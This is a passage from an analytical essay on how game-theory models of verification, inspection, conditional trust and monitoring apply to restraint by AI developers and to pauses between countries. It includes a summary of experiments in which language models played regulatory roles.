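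Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Refusing inspection can thus raise a false alarm. An AI developer that turns evaluators away may be secretly racing, or it may fear that its methods will reach a competitor.

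Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty between the world wars and during the Cold War. In the interwar years, Britain resisted inspections because it feared exposing its forces' weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. The arms races in all three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their size makes the problem hard to dismiss, although it doesn't show how many failed agreements the problem explains.

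The running example can include this cost. Let e be the value of the secrets that a developer gives away by accepting a check. It could instead refuse the check, race and do without the trust. Restraint therefore has to satisfy a further condition,

(1 − f)V ≥ 25 + e.

Suppose a limited check has a detection rate of 70%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and an exposure cost of 5. A developer will accept the check if trust is worth at least 37.5, but trust must be worth at least 50 to make racing unprofitable. Now suppose fuller access raises the detection rate to 90% and the exposure cost to 20. Trust worth 36 would deter a developer that had accepted the check, but the developer won't accept it unless trust is worth at least 56, which is more than the 50 needed with the limited check.

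Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be mild for an AI agreement that covers only superintelligence, because rivals can already see very large data centres being built and states could keep those centres separate from the computers that run military AI. They also expect states to accept some exposure because a race is so dangerous. But seeing a data centre from outside doesn't show what is running inside it. Daley points out that someone who monitored its work closely could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

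Better technology won't necessarily solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can make an agreement harder to reach when the information they collect also gives a military advantage. Daley expects a vicious circle in AI, where a country that fears what others could infer from its logs releases less data, and its rival, now less sure of its compliance, asks for more access. He recommends giving the inspected side a way to confirm what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of sensitive information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley thinks it is still conjecture that their methods would work against a hostile state.

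Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but seismologists could not work out from that how many inspections were needed. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests.

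### How much monitoring two rivals need

Even an accurate and discreet check is useless if its result arrives too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much monitoring would sustain a pause between two countries, and whether they would pay for it. One country leads in AI and the other is six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while they continue safety research, but either could secretly resume. Each country's payoffs before the cost of monitoring are:

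| | Other country pauses | Other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan derives these payoffs, which form a prisoner's dilemma, from the risk of catastrophe, the value of controlling the technology and the costs of development. Survival is worth 1. Control of the technology is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and a pause that both countries keep is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

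Monitoring can change it. If a country discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, which is better than continuing to wait as long as 1.0 is more than 0.6. The cheat then also gets 1.0. Let q be the chance of discovery in time. Cheating is worth q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 on average, and it doesn't pay if this is no more than 2.5. That requires

q ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

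Such a low detection rate is enough because, compared with keeping the pause, a developer that cheats gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so the leader has a response window of 12 months in which it can still act. For a 32% chance of discovering a continuing secret advance within that window, monitoring must be able to uncover it at an average rate of at least 0.032 times a month, or about once in 31 months. This minimum rate rises as the window shrinks, because monitors have less time to find anything.

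The amount the countries are willing to pay for monitoring sets the upper bound on the discovery rate. In Gan's example, a rate of one discovery a month would cost each country 27. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than mutual racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At the start, the required monitoring costs each country about 0.86, so both are still better off than if they raced.

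The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would still let a secret advance succeed 68% of the time. This hardly matters if both governments calculate as Gan assumes, because neither has anything to gain by trying. But the risk is serious if one of them overestimates its chances or values control more than its rival believes, since it may then try anyway. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2 to each country. Even if both countries spent everything they stood to gain from the pause on monitoring, a secret advance that began on the first day would succeed about half of the time.

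### Why the response window shrinks

Neither country's models improve during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts in the second year therefore has more computing power than one that starts on the first day, and takes less time to close the same gap.

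| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Without an agreement, each country gets 1.0. The pause is slightly better than that at month 18 but worse at month 24. The lower and upper bounds meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would agree to pay for it.

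If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough and the pause is supportable through month 31.8. The calculation stops there because a follower that cheated any later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing power doubles every three months, the pause is supportable for 10.9 months instead of 18.9. If the follower's safety research matches the leader's, the pause is supportable for 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

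A fixed standard for detection can therefore become useless even if nobody relaxes it. An agreement might require inspectors to find any secret advance within a year, which is fast enough on the first day of the pause. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

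Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but long enough if the cost is halved. If the leading American AI companies are only a few months apart, a pause between them would probably also need fast and cheap checks.

These dates depend on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan assumes, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. Even with enough monitoring to make a pause possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by advancing too, and less on average by pausing, since it may not discover the cheating in time.

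The assumption about what counts as losing matters just as much. Gan assumes a country has lost once its rival's models overtake its own. But in the simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. How soon the follower overtakes the leader matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to coerce its rival.

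Gan also leaves out false alarms, which could considerably shorten the time during which a pause is workable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false finding ends a pause both countries are keeping, and each falls back to a payoff of 1.0. Keeping the pause is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time has to rise from 32% to 39%, and the countries will also pay for less monitoring because the pause is worth less to them. The shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to about 9.8, and the follower's window falls below that at about month 8.

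### How misread actions start and end mistrust

A false alarm may also change how the two sides treat each other for years. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) study two sides that meet repeatedly and take turns acting first. As in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, each side is either normal or bad, and a bad one is always hostile. The only errors are false alarms, in which a peaceful act looks hostile.

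Suppose, for illustration, that a normal side gets 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual hostility, −2 from being peaceful towards a hostile opponent, and 0.5 from being hostile towards a peaceful one. Each side initially thinks the other is 10% likely to be bad, and 10% of peaceful acts look hostile. A normal side that acts first will then be peaceful if it puts the chance of a bad opponent below about 26%.

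Suppose both sides are normal but B misreads A's first peaceful act. B now thinks A is 53% likely to be bad, so it is hostile on its turn. A can't tell whether B is bad, B misread A, or A is misreading B, so A's estimate that B is bad rises to 37%. That is also above 26%, so A responds with hostility, which strengthens B's suspicion. Neither side tries peace again, although both would have preferred it and only B made a mistake.

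The outcome is very different if both sides can see how each act was read. A knows that B is hostile because it misread A, so A doesn't think worse of B and keeps acting peacefully until B reads it correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal sides will eventually settle into peace in this case, however unlucky they are at first. A verifier should therefore tell a developer when it has failed a check, and why. This may be difficult when the evidence came from a spy or an employee, because revealing it could expose the source.

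Mistrust can also end because the two sides forget how it began. In another version of the model, each side remembers only how the other seemed to act last time. Hostility soon after a fresh start suggests that the other side is bad. Later hostility is weaker evidence about either side, because they have had more time to fall into conflict by accident. In the example, the estimated probability that a hostile opponent is bad falls from 53% after the first meeting to 37%, 29% and then 24% over the next three. At the fifth meeting, a normal side is therefore willing to try peace again. Peace lasts until the next misreading, so the two sides cycle between conflict and reconciliation.

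In this version, more accurate observation reduces conflict by less than it reduces errors. If only 2% of peaceful acts look hostile instead of 10%, conflicts start less often. But each apparent act of hostility is stronger evidence of bad intentions, and a fresh start comes every 14 meetings instead of every four. The share of meetings with some hostility falls only from 23% to 14%, and it would stay near 12% even if errors became extremely rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that outsiders who want to reduce conflict should also try to reduce the initial suspicion, because conflict disappears only if both suspicion and errors do.

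In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, each side cares only about the present meeting, but companies and governments usually look further ahead. A patient developer might make a peaceful gesture during a conflict because it expects to benefit later. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that leaders can break a cycle of conflict with such gestures, especially ones that are hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team in 1995, when many people still associated it with apartheid.

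An outside party can also reduce false alarms by repeating a check before it withdraws its trust. Suppose it runs the check with a 70% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate twice, independently, and a developer loses trust only if it fails both times. The false-alarm rate falls to 4%, but the detection rate falls to 49%, so the trust needed rises from 50 to 56. This is slightly worse for the outside party in a single encounter, but if it expects to deal with the same developer for years, it may prefer to offer a little more trust and make one-fifth as many false accusations.

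## What happens when many users and developers adapt to one another

In the running example, the outside party checked every developer every time, and its trust was always worth the same. But people who keep finding nothing wrong tend to check less, and safety work may then no longer earn developers anything. Users and regulators also notice how others like them are doing and change their behaviour. Evolutionary game theory studies such changes by following whole populations instead of two players who reason everything out.

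### How strategies spread

Each member of a population follows a simple strategy, such as always releasing safe products. Members meet, earn payoffs and sometimes compare their payoffs with those of another member of their own population. A member who finds that the other earns more will probably copy the other's strategy, so strategies that earn more become more common.

In the finite populations of 100 members described below, a member copies another's strategy with a probability of about 60% if the other earns 4 points more, and 50% if both earn the same. A good strategy can therefore die out through bad luck. Members also occasionally try a strategy at random, which can bring back one that had disappeared. Other versions assume very large populations, in which luck averages out and a strategy spreads whenever it earns more than the average.

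Such a model can show whether good behaviour would survive once somebody tried a less demanding strategy. It can't predict when a change will happen, because a simulated round doesn't correspond to any particular length of time. The modeller invents the payoffs, and only strategies the modeller has listed can appear. Copying is also a more plausible account of how millions of users behave than of how a few frontier developers do, because those developers plan ahead and study each other closely. The thresholds in these models are therefore more useful than the exact shares of each strategy they produce.

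### Users who judge the regulator

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models populations of users, developers and regulators. Each game involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user adopts the developer's product or refuses it. A safe product costs the developer 0.5 more to make than an unsafe one. Each adoption earns the developer 4 and brings the regulator 4 in funding, for example through a tax on sales. The regulator can spend 0.5 on effective enforcement. If it then catches an unsafe developer, the developer loses 1.5 and the regulator spends another 0.5 on the punishment.

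The user gains 4 from a safe product. An unsafe one may still be slightly useful, or it may do the user more harm than good.

The table compares users who adopt everything with users who adopt only if the regulator is effective. The first number is the developer's payoff and the second is the regulator's.

| Developer | Regulator | Users who adopt everything | Users who require an effective regulator |
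|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 3.5, 4 | −0.5, 0 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5, 3 | 2.5, 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

If users adopt everything, a regulator always earns more by not enforcing, and developers then earn more by being unsafe. Heavier fines don't help, because no regulator has a reason to impose them. If users require an effective regulator, one that doesn't enforce loses its funding, so regulators earn more by enforcing. A developer facing enforcement earns 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe.

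For all users to keep adopting on this condition and all developers to stay safe, the payoff equations require enforcement to cost less than the funding that adoption brings in (here 0.5 versus 4) and safety to cost less than the fine (0.5 versus 1.5). When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement to 5, it exceeded this funding, and conditional trust no longer sustained safety. They consider high enforcement costs plausible for frontier AI because evaluators need expensive hardware and must compete with developers for experts.

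The arrangement can fail to start even when both conditions are met. With these numbers, developers earn more by being safe only if more than a third of their encounters involve both a user who adopts and a regulator that enforces. If half of users are willing to adopt and half of regulators enforce, only a quarter of encounters involve both, so unsafe conduct spreads.

Conditional trust can also leave users worse off. Suppose an unsafe product is worth 0.8 to a user, but enforcement is too expensive for any regulator. Users who adopt everything get 0.8, while those who insist on an effective regulator get nothing. Alalawi and colleagues found less adoption with conditional trust in this case. The lost benefit might be acceptable if unsafe products harmed other people, but the model includes only harm to the user.

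Users in this model judge the regulator, not the developer. They buy an unsafe product as readily as a safe one if the regulator is effective, so only the fine gives developers a reason to be safe. If the fine were only 0.3, developers would be unsafe however carefully users chose which regulators to trust.

### Language models in the three roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same payoffs and asked them to choose. One agent played the user, one the developer and one the regulator. In each game all three ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now well out of date. The agents couldn't communicate. They played either a single round or ten rounds in which they could react to earlier choices.

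In the single-round games with conditional trust, the two models behaved in opposite ways:

| | Enforcement costs 0.5 | Enforcement costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | Mostly adoption, safety and enforcement | Conditional trust doesn't sustain safety |
| GPT-4o | Mostly adoption, safety and enforcement | Mostly adoption, safety and enforcement |
| Mistral Large | Mostly no adoption, safety or enforcement | Mostly no adoption, safety or enforcement |

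Without conditional trust, GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt, while Mistral's agents often chose adoption, safety and enforcement, even when enforcement cost 5. Conditional trust therefore improved the outcome with GPT-4o and worsened it with Mistral.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the departures from the theory, but didn't test them. The models may have absorbed opinions about real regulators from their training data, they may be poor at the mathematics, or they may react differently to particular payoffs.

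When enforcement costs are low, the payoffs allow both results. If the user adopts and the regulator enforces, the developer does best by being safe. The user and the regulator also do best by cooperating when the other two agents do. But if the user refuses to adopt, a regulator that enforces loses 0.5 with no benefit, and so does a developer that makes a safe product. A user facing an unsafe developer and an ineffective regulator gets nothing whether or not it adopts, so it has no reason to start. GPT-4o and Mistral may have differed because they predicted different behavior from the other agents, as players in an assurance game can.

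This doesn't explain the games in which enforcement cost 5. GPT-4o's regulators usually enforced even though it left them with −1 instead of 0. Mistral's regulators did something similar in the games without conditional trust, where enforcement brought no extra funding as long as developers were safe.

The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers gave one agent a personality, such as a strict regulator or a user who dislikes risk, both models mostly ended up with no adoption, unsafe products and no enforcement, although GPT-4o had cooperated under the same payoffs without a personality. The ten-round games are inconclusive because the researchers report in the results that Mistral's agents still largely cooperated with conditional trust, but conclude in the discussion that repeated play leads users not to trust under that condition.

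The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to conditional trust. It better supports caution about letting language models make regulatory decisions, since changing the model could reverse the outcome.

### Where users get their information

Conditional trust requires users to know which regulators are effective, and most people can't find this out themselves. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth population, commentators such as journalists who recommend whether to adopt a product. Users either follow the recommendations or never adopt. A commentator can either pay to investigate, which always leads to the right recommendation, or guess for free. Commentators gain reputation when they are right and lose some when they are wrong.

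In one version, commentators investigate developers. Users then refuse unsafe products directly, so a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing. No fine is needed, and regulators stop enforcing because they gain nothing from it. Safe conduct remains more profitable until safety costs a developer almost 4, compared with 1.5 when the fine was the only deterrent. Here users place conditional trust in the developer itself, as the outside party does in the running example.

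In the other version, commentators investigate regulators. Balabanova and colleagues find that full cooperation is stable under the two conditions from the three-population model, plus a third for the commentators. If everyone follows the recommendations, investigating is worthwhile when its cost is less than the chance that a guess is wrong times the sum of the reputation gained by being right and lost by being wrong. If guesses are wrong half the time, that sum must be more than 1 when an investigation costs 0.5, and more than 10 when it costs 5.

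Poor information weakens a regulator's incentive to enforce, much as errors weakened the developer's incentive in the running example. If commentators misjudge one regulator in five, an effective regulator receives 80% of the possible funding and an ineffective one 20%. Enforcement then pays only if it costs less than 2.4, instead of 4. If commentators are wrong half the time, effective and ineffective regulators receive the same funding, so enforcement never pays.

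The model keeps the error rate of a guess fixed, which probably overstates commentators' incentive to investigate. As developers behave better, a commentator gains less by investigating them. If 95% of products are safe, a commentator who calls everything safe will be wrong only 5% of the time. The reputation at stake would then have to be more than 10, instead of more than 1, to justify an investigation that costs 0.5.

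Balabanova and colleagues also ran single-round games with GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Commentators usually investigated if the reputational reward was high enough. Developers mostly acted safely when commentators investigated developers, but less so when commentators investigated regulators. Regulators mostly didn't enforce in either case, although the evolutionary model predicted that investigating them would make enforcement more common.

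### Trust as less frequent checking

Users in the models so far make a single choice about whether to adopt. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, treat trust instead as reduced checking. A user deals with the same developer for ten rounds and can pay to find out whether its product was safe. The developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. Users follow one of five strategies:

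- Always adopt and never check.
- Never adopt.
- Adopt in the first round, check every round, and afterwards adopt only if the product was safe in the previous round.
- Start in the same way, but after three safe rounds in a row keep adopting and check only a quarter of the time. If a check finds unsafe conduct, go back to checking every round.
- Start in the same way, but after three unsafe rounds in a row stop adopting and check only a quarter of the time. If a check finds safe conduct, go back to checking every round.

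Let e be the cost of a check, c the extra cost of making a product safe, and v the penalty for selling an unsafe one. A safe product is worth 4 to a user, and an unsafe one is worth −0.8. A sale is worth 4 to the developer.

Against users who always adopt, a safe developer earns 4 − c in each round and an unsafe one earns 4 − v. Because these users never check, the developer makes the sale either way, so it does better by being safe only if the penalty, v, is greater than c.

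Bashir and colleagues set c at 0.5 and v at 0.1 in their simulations, so the penalty alone was too small. A safe developer then earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. The other average payoffs per round are:

| User's strategy | User's payoff if the developer is safe | User's payoff if it is unsafe | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 4 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
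| Checks every round | 4 − e | −0.08 − e | 0.39 |
| Checks less after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475e | −0.08 − e | 0.39 |
| Checks less after three unsafe rounds | 4 − e | −0.08 − 0.475e | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer gains 0.4 per round from a user who always adopts, but loses 3.11 with one who checks, because that user adopts only once. A small minority of checkers can therefore protect everyone else. When every user either always adopts or uses one of the three checking strategies, developers do better by being safe if at least 11.4% of users check.

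### The cycle of checking and neglect

Users have an incentive to leave checking to others. While developers are safe, a user who never checks gets a payoff of 4 and a user who checks gets less, so users copy those who never check. Once fewer than 11.4% of users check, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones, and other developers begin to copy them. Users who adopted without checking are then worse off. If enough of them start checking, safe developers earn more again and safety spreads, at which point users who check again get less than those who don't.

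What happens next depends on the cost of a check. Bashir and colleagues simulated very large populations, starting with equal numbers of every type:

| Cost of a check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Small | Developers became safe, and most users used a checking strategy |
| 0.5 | Checking and safety rose and fell in cycles |
| 1 | Users at first adopted without checking, then stopped adopting, and developers stayed unsafe |

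The payoffs help to explain the difference. For each cost, there is a range over which the best checking strategy beats both adopting blindly and never adopting:

| Cost of a check | Share of developers that are safe when checking is best |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% to 93% |
| 0.5 | 8% to 49% |
| 1 | 16% to 20% |

If a check costs 0.1, users have reason to start checking once more than 7% of developers are unsafe. If it costs 0.5, they have reason to start only once more than half are. By then many users have bought unsafe products, but checking can still recover because it is better than refusing to adopt as long as more than 8% of developers are safe. At a cost of 1, checking is the best choice only briefly as more developers become unsafe, so users go almost directly from adopting without checking to not adopting. Once nobody is adopting, a developer that made its product safe would pay 0.5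 and still sell nothing.

Once this happens, a higher penalty doesn't restore trust by itself. Whenever unsafe products harm users, it is stable for nobody to adopt and every developer to be unsafe, even if v is greater than c. The penalty applies only to products that somebody adopts, so it doesn't deter these developers. Someone would have to persuade a group of users to try the products again and check them.

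The good outcome with cheap checks may also be less secure than it looks. Bashir and colleagues find that universal adoption of safe products is stable only if v is greater than c, which wasn't true in this simulation. If checks cost anything, users who never check have a small advantage while developers are safe. Very cheap checks could therefore delay the decline in checking for a long time without preventing it.

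A regulator can go through the same cycle. Alalawi and colleagues tried paying regulators for catching unsafe developers instead of using conditional trust. In their simulations, each catch was worth 1.5 to a regulator after the cost of punishment, and enforcement cost 0.5. If all users adopt, a regulator earns more by enforcing only when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers earn more by being safe only when more than a third of regulators are enforcing. When enforcement succeeds, regulators have fewer unsafe developers to catch, so they lose the income that paid for enforcement. In the three-population model, conditional trust solves this problem by funding regulators when people adopt products, whether or not there is anyone to catch. A single verifier that has to pay for each inspection is similarly tempted to stop.

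Bashir and colleagues also tested users and developers that learn from their own results instead of copying others. They ran the simulation 50 times with 100 users and 100 developers, each choosing at random 1% of the time. Safe development persisted when a check cost 1, declined at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. When users and developers chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. When they instead reacted more strongly to each new result, every developer was unsafe once the cost reached 1.5.

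Slow learning and random choices helped because they kept some users checking after it had stopped seeming worthwhile. An outside party could do this deliberately by paying for a fixed number of checks each year and refusing to cut them after a run of good results. With these payoffs, it would need to keep only about one user in nine checking, but it would have to keep paying even when the checks appeared to find nothing.

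### What the models leave out

Developers in these models learn from each other but don't race. A developer never loses sales because another moved faster, and there is no prize for finishing first. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies.

Adding a prize could reverse the results. Over ten rounds with a user who checks, a developer in *Trust or Check?* earns 35 by being safe and 3.9 by being unsafe. If being unsafe also raised its chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 by five percentage points, the developer would gain 50 on average. That is more than the 31.1 it would lose in sales, so it would be unsafe even if every user checked every round. As in the race model discussed earlier, users have much less influence when the prize is large compared with ordinary sales. They would have more influence if the developer needed their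 money to stay in the race, but investors might provide that money instead.

In the simulations with a checking cost of 0.5, each unsafe period in the cycle ends when enough users check and stop buying from unsafe developers, who lose little by becoming safe again. If one of those developers had already won a decisive prize, and with it a lasting lead, the users' refusal to buy would come too late.

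## When withholding trust stops being a credible threat

Users who stop buying after a developer has already won act too late, and some outside parties would never refuse to trust a developer. In the running example, the outside party always trusted developers that passed a check and always refused those that failed. A developer will give something up only if it already expects this behavior, and it often has reason to expect otherwise.

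Suspicion is credible if the outside party, once it has the result of a check, would itself choose to trust a developer that passed and refuse one that failed. Suppose it trusts a developer with probability u after a pass and w after a failure. Restraint then pays when

(u − w)(q − f)V ≥ 25.

With a detection rate of 70%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and trust worth 60, (q − f)V is 30, so u has to exceed w by at least 83 percentage points. An outside party that trusts 90% of the developers that pass and refuses 90% of those that fail reaches only 80 points, which gives developers too little reason to hold back even though the party nearly always does what it said it would. If its trust were worth 100, a difference of 50 points would be enough.

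### Explaining away a failed check

Suppose an outside party does better to trust a developer whenever the developer is more than 60% likely to be holding back. Before the check, it is 90% confident that the developer is. Out of 1,000 such developers, 900 are holding back, and 180 of those fail the check. The other 100 are racing, and 70 of them fail. Of the 250 that fail, 72% are holding back, so the outside party still does better to trust a developer that fails.

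This can happen even if nobody is gullible or corrupt. The failure probably was a false alarm, and the developer will have an explanation ready, such as a badly configured test. But if developers expect the outside party to accept such explanations, they have no reason to hold back, and the outside party's 90% confidence will soon be out of date.

In this example, the share of developers holding back settles at 84%, where a developer that fails is exactly 60% likely to be holding back. If the share is higher, the outside party forgives failures, so racing is more profitable. If it is somewhat lower, the outside party withholds trust from every developer that fails, and because trust is worth 60, holding back is more profitable. The share stays at 84% only if the outside party withholds trust after 83% of failures, which makes the two choices equally profitable.

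The range in which suspicion is credible depends on the threshold. With the same check, the limits are:

| Trust threshold | Trusts after a pass if its initial belief is at least | Refuses after a failure if its initial belief is below |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 54% |
| 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 95% | 88% | 98.5% |

The customer with a 25% threshold keeps buying from a developer that has failed once if the customer thinks restraint is more than 54% likely, so customers like this can't push the likelihood of restraint above that level. The regulator with a 95% threshold stays suspicious until restraint is almost certain. But if the regulator starts out less than 88% confident of restraint, a single pass won't satisfy it, so it can't credibly offer a reward for passing.

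The outside party can do better under a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the party with the 60% threshold has to refuse every developer that fails, whatever the party believes. All developers then hold back. If the party gains 2 by trusting a restrained developer and loses 3 by trusting one that races, it gains 1.6 on average, because 80% of developers pass. Without the rule it would gain 1.2.

The rule is hard to keep, though, because the case for making an exception is strongest when the rule is working perfectly. Every developer is then holding back, so the outside party knows that every failure is a false alarm. Each time it refuses, it loses 2 and a careful developer loses 60.

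The outside party can make a few exceptions. If it announced that it would refuse slightly more than 83% of failed developers, chosen at random, all developers would still hold back. Without an announced rule, it refuses almost the same share, but only 84% of developers hold back. The announcement makes the difference because, without it, the outside party is unwilling to refuse anyone unless some developers race.

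The threat to withhold trust is also more credible when a check raises fewer false alarms. The harsh check described earlier fails half of all careful developers, so the outside party would start to forgive failures on it once restraint reached 75%. The gentle check fails no careful developers, so a failure proves that a developer is racing and can't be dismissed as a false alarm.

A second independent check has a similar effect. The outside party that was still 72% confident after one failed check would be only 42% confident after two. If it refuses only developers that fail both, restraint can settle at about 95% instead of 84%, provided its trust is worth at least 56.

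### When checking costs too much

An outside party may also stop checking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the mathematics of situations in which an inspector has limited resources and the party it inspects can gain by breaking the rules and hiding it. This work grew out of arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing, insurance and pollution.

Suppose a check never makes mistakes but costs the verifier 2. If a developer races and nobody notices, the verifier loses 25, and catching it saves 20 of that. The developer gains 25 by racing and loses trust worth 60 if a check catches it. Without a check, the verifier trusts it. The verifier's payoff comes first, and the numbers are invented:

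| | Developer holds back | Developer races |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | −2, 60 | −7, 25 |
| Verifier doesn't check | 0, 60 | −25, 85 |

No cell in this table is stable. If the verifier always checks, the developer holds back, and the verifier would then gain 2 by not checking. If the verifier doesn't check, the developer races, and the verifier should check again. Users who copied one another went through a similar cycle. Two players who think ahead will instead make their choices unpredictable.

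The verifier will choose at random only if checking and not checking are equally good for it. A check lowers its payoff by 2 but saves it 20 if the developer is racing, so the probability of racing has to be 10%. The developer is indifferent between racing and holding back if the chance of a check is 25/60, or about 42%. The 10% violation rate persists however long the two play.

Making trust worth more to developers doesn't make them race less often, because the rate of racing depends on the verifier's own costs and benefits. If trust were worth 120 instead of 60, the verifier would check only 21% of the time, and developers would still race 10% of the time. Halving the cost of a check would reduce racing to 5%. If a check cost more than 20, the verifier would never check.

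The verifier can get the developer to hold back by announcing in advance how often it will check and committing to that rate. Suppose it commits to checking 45% of the time. Racing is then worth 58 on average to the developer and holding back is worth 60, so it holds back. The verifier spends 0.9 on checks, whereas it lost an average of 2.5 without the commitment. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. The verifier should keep the dates secret, since a developer that knew them could hold back only on those days.

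Evaluators often have a fixed number of inspections instead of an inspection rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector that has fewer inspections than periods and faces an opponent that can count them. The opponent keeps what it gains from each undetected violation, and the game ends if the inspector catches one. The inspector doesn't need to know whether it missed earlier violations, because its best plan is the same either way.

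If an inspector has one visit to make in three periods, and the penalty is as large as the gain from a violation, it should visit in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the last with probability 1/2. The last period needs more weight because an opponent that has not yet been visited knows that a visit is due, and will comply rather than risk the penalty. In one example in *Recursive Inspection Games*, an opponent that plans up to two violations commits one in the first period with probability 5/12. If the inspector can commit to its plan, the opponent complies as long as a visit remains.

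After the evaluator's last visit, a developer can break the rules in every remaining period. An evaluator that has four visits a year and uses them all by September has no threat to make in October. It would do better to keep the number of visits secret or save one for the end of the year.

This reasoning can also allow for mistakes. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspections over time that sometimes raise false alarms. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the inspection procedure leads the inspected party to comply. The textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms.

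But a developer has to believe the announcement. Once every developer is holding back, the checks find nothing, and the verifier saves 2 whenever it quietly skips one. It could deal with this by setting the money aside beforehand and publishing how many checks it has done.

A verifier may also prefer not to find anything. In von Stengel's more general version of the game, even a violation that is caught is worse for the inspector than no violation, because it shows that the inspections failed to deter. If people blamed a verifier for the violations it found but not for those it missed, it would save less than 20 by catching a racer. If that blame reduced the saving to 10, the violation rate would double to 20%.

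### When refusing hurts the outside party

Someone who catches a developer racing still has to decide whether to respond. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a country that discovers its rival's secret advance can restart its own programme or keep waiting. The agreement depends on the rival believing that the other country would restart.

Gan derives the condition for this. Restarting recovers half of the control over AI. That half is worth 2, but only if the country survives the race, which has a probability of 60%, so the expected benefit is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. Because survival alone is worth 1, the added risk lowers the expected payoff by another 0.2, for a total loss of 0.8. The benefit is larger than the loss, so the country restarts, and its rival should expect it to.

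A more dangerous race makes both countries want a pause more, but it also makes their threats to end the pause less credible. If the chance of catastrophe with both countries racing were above 53% instead of 40%, a country would do better to keep waiting even after catching its rival cheating, so no amount of monitoring would deter the rival.

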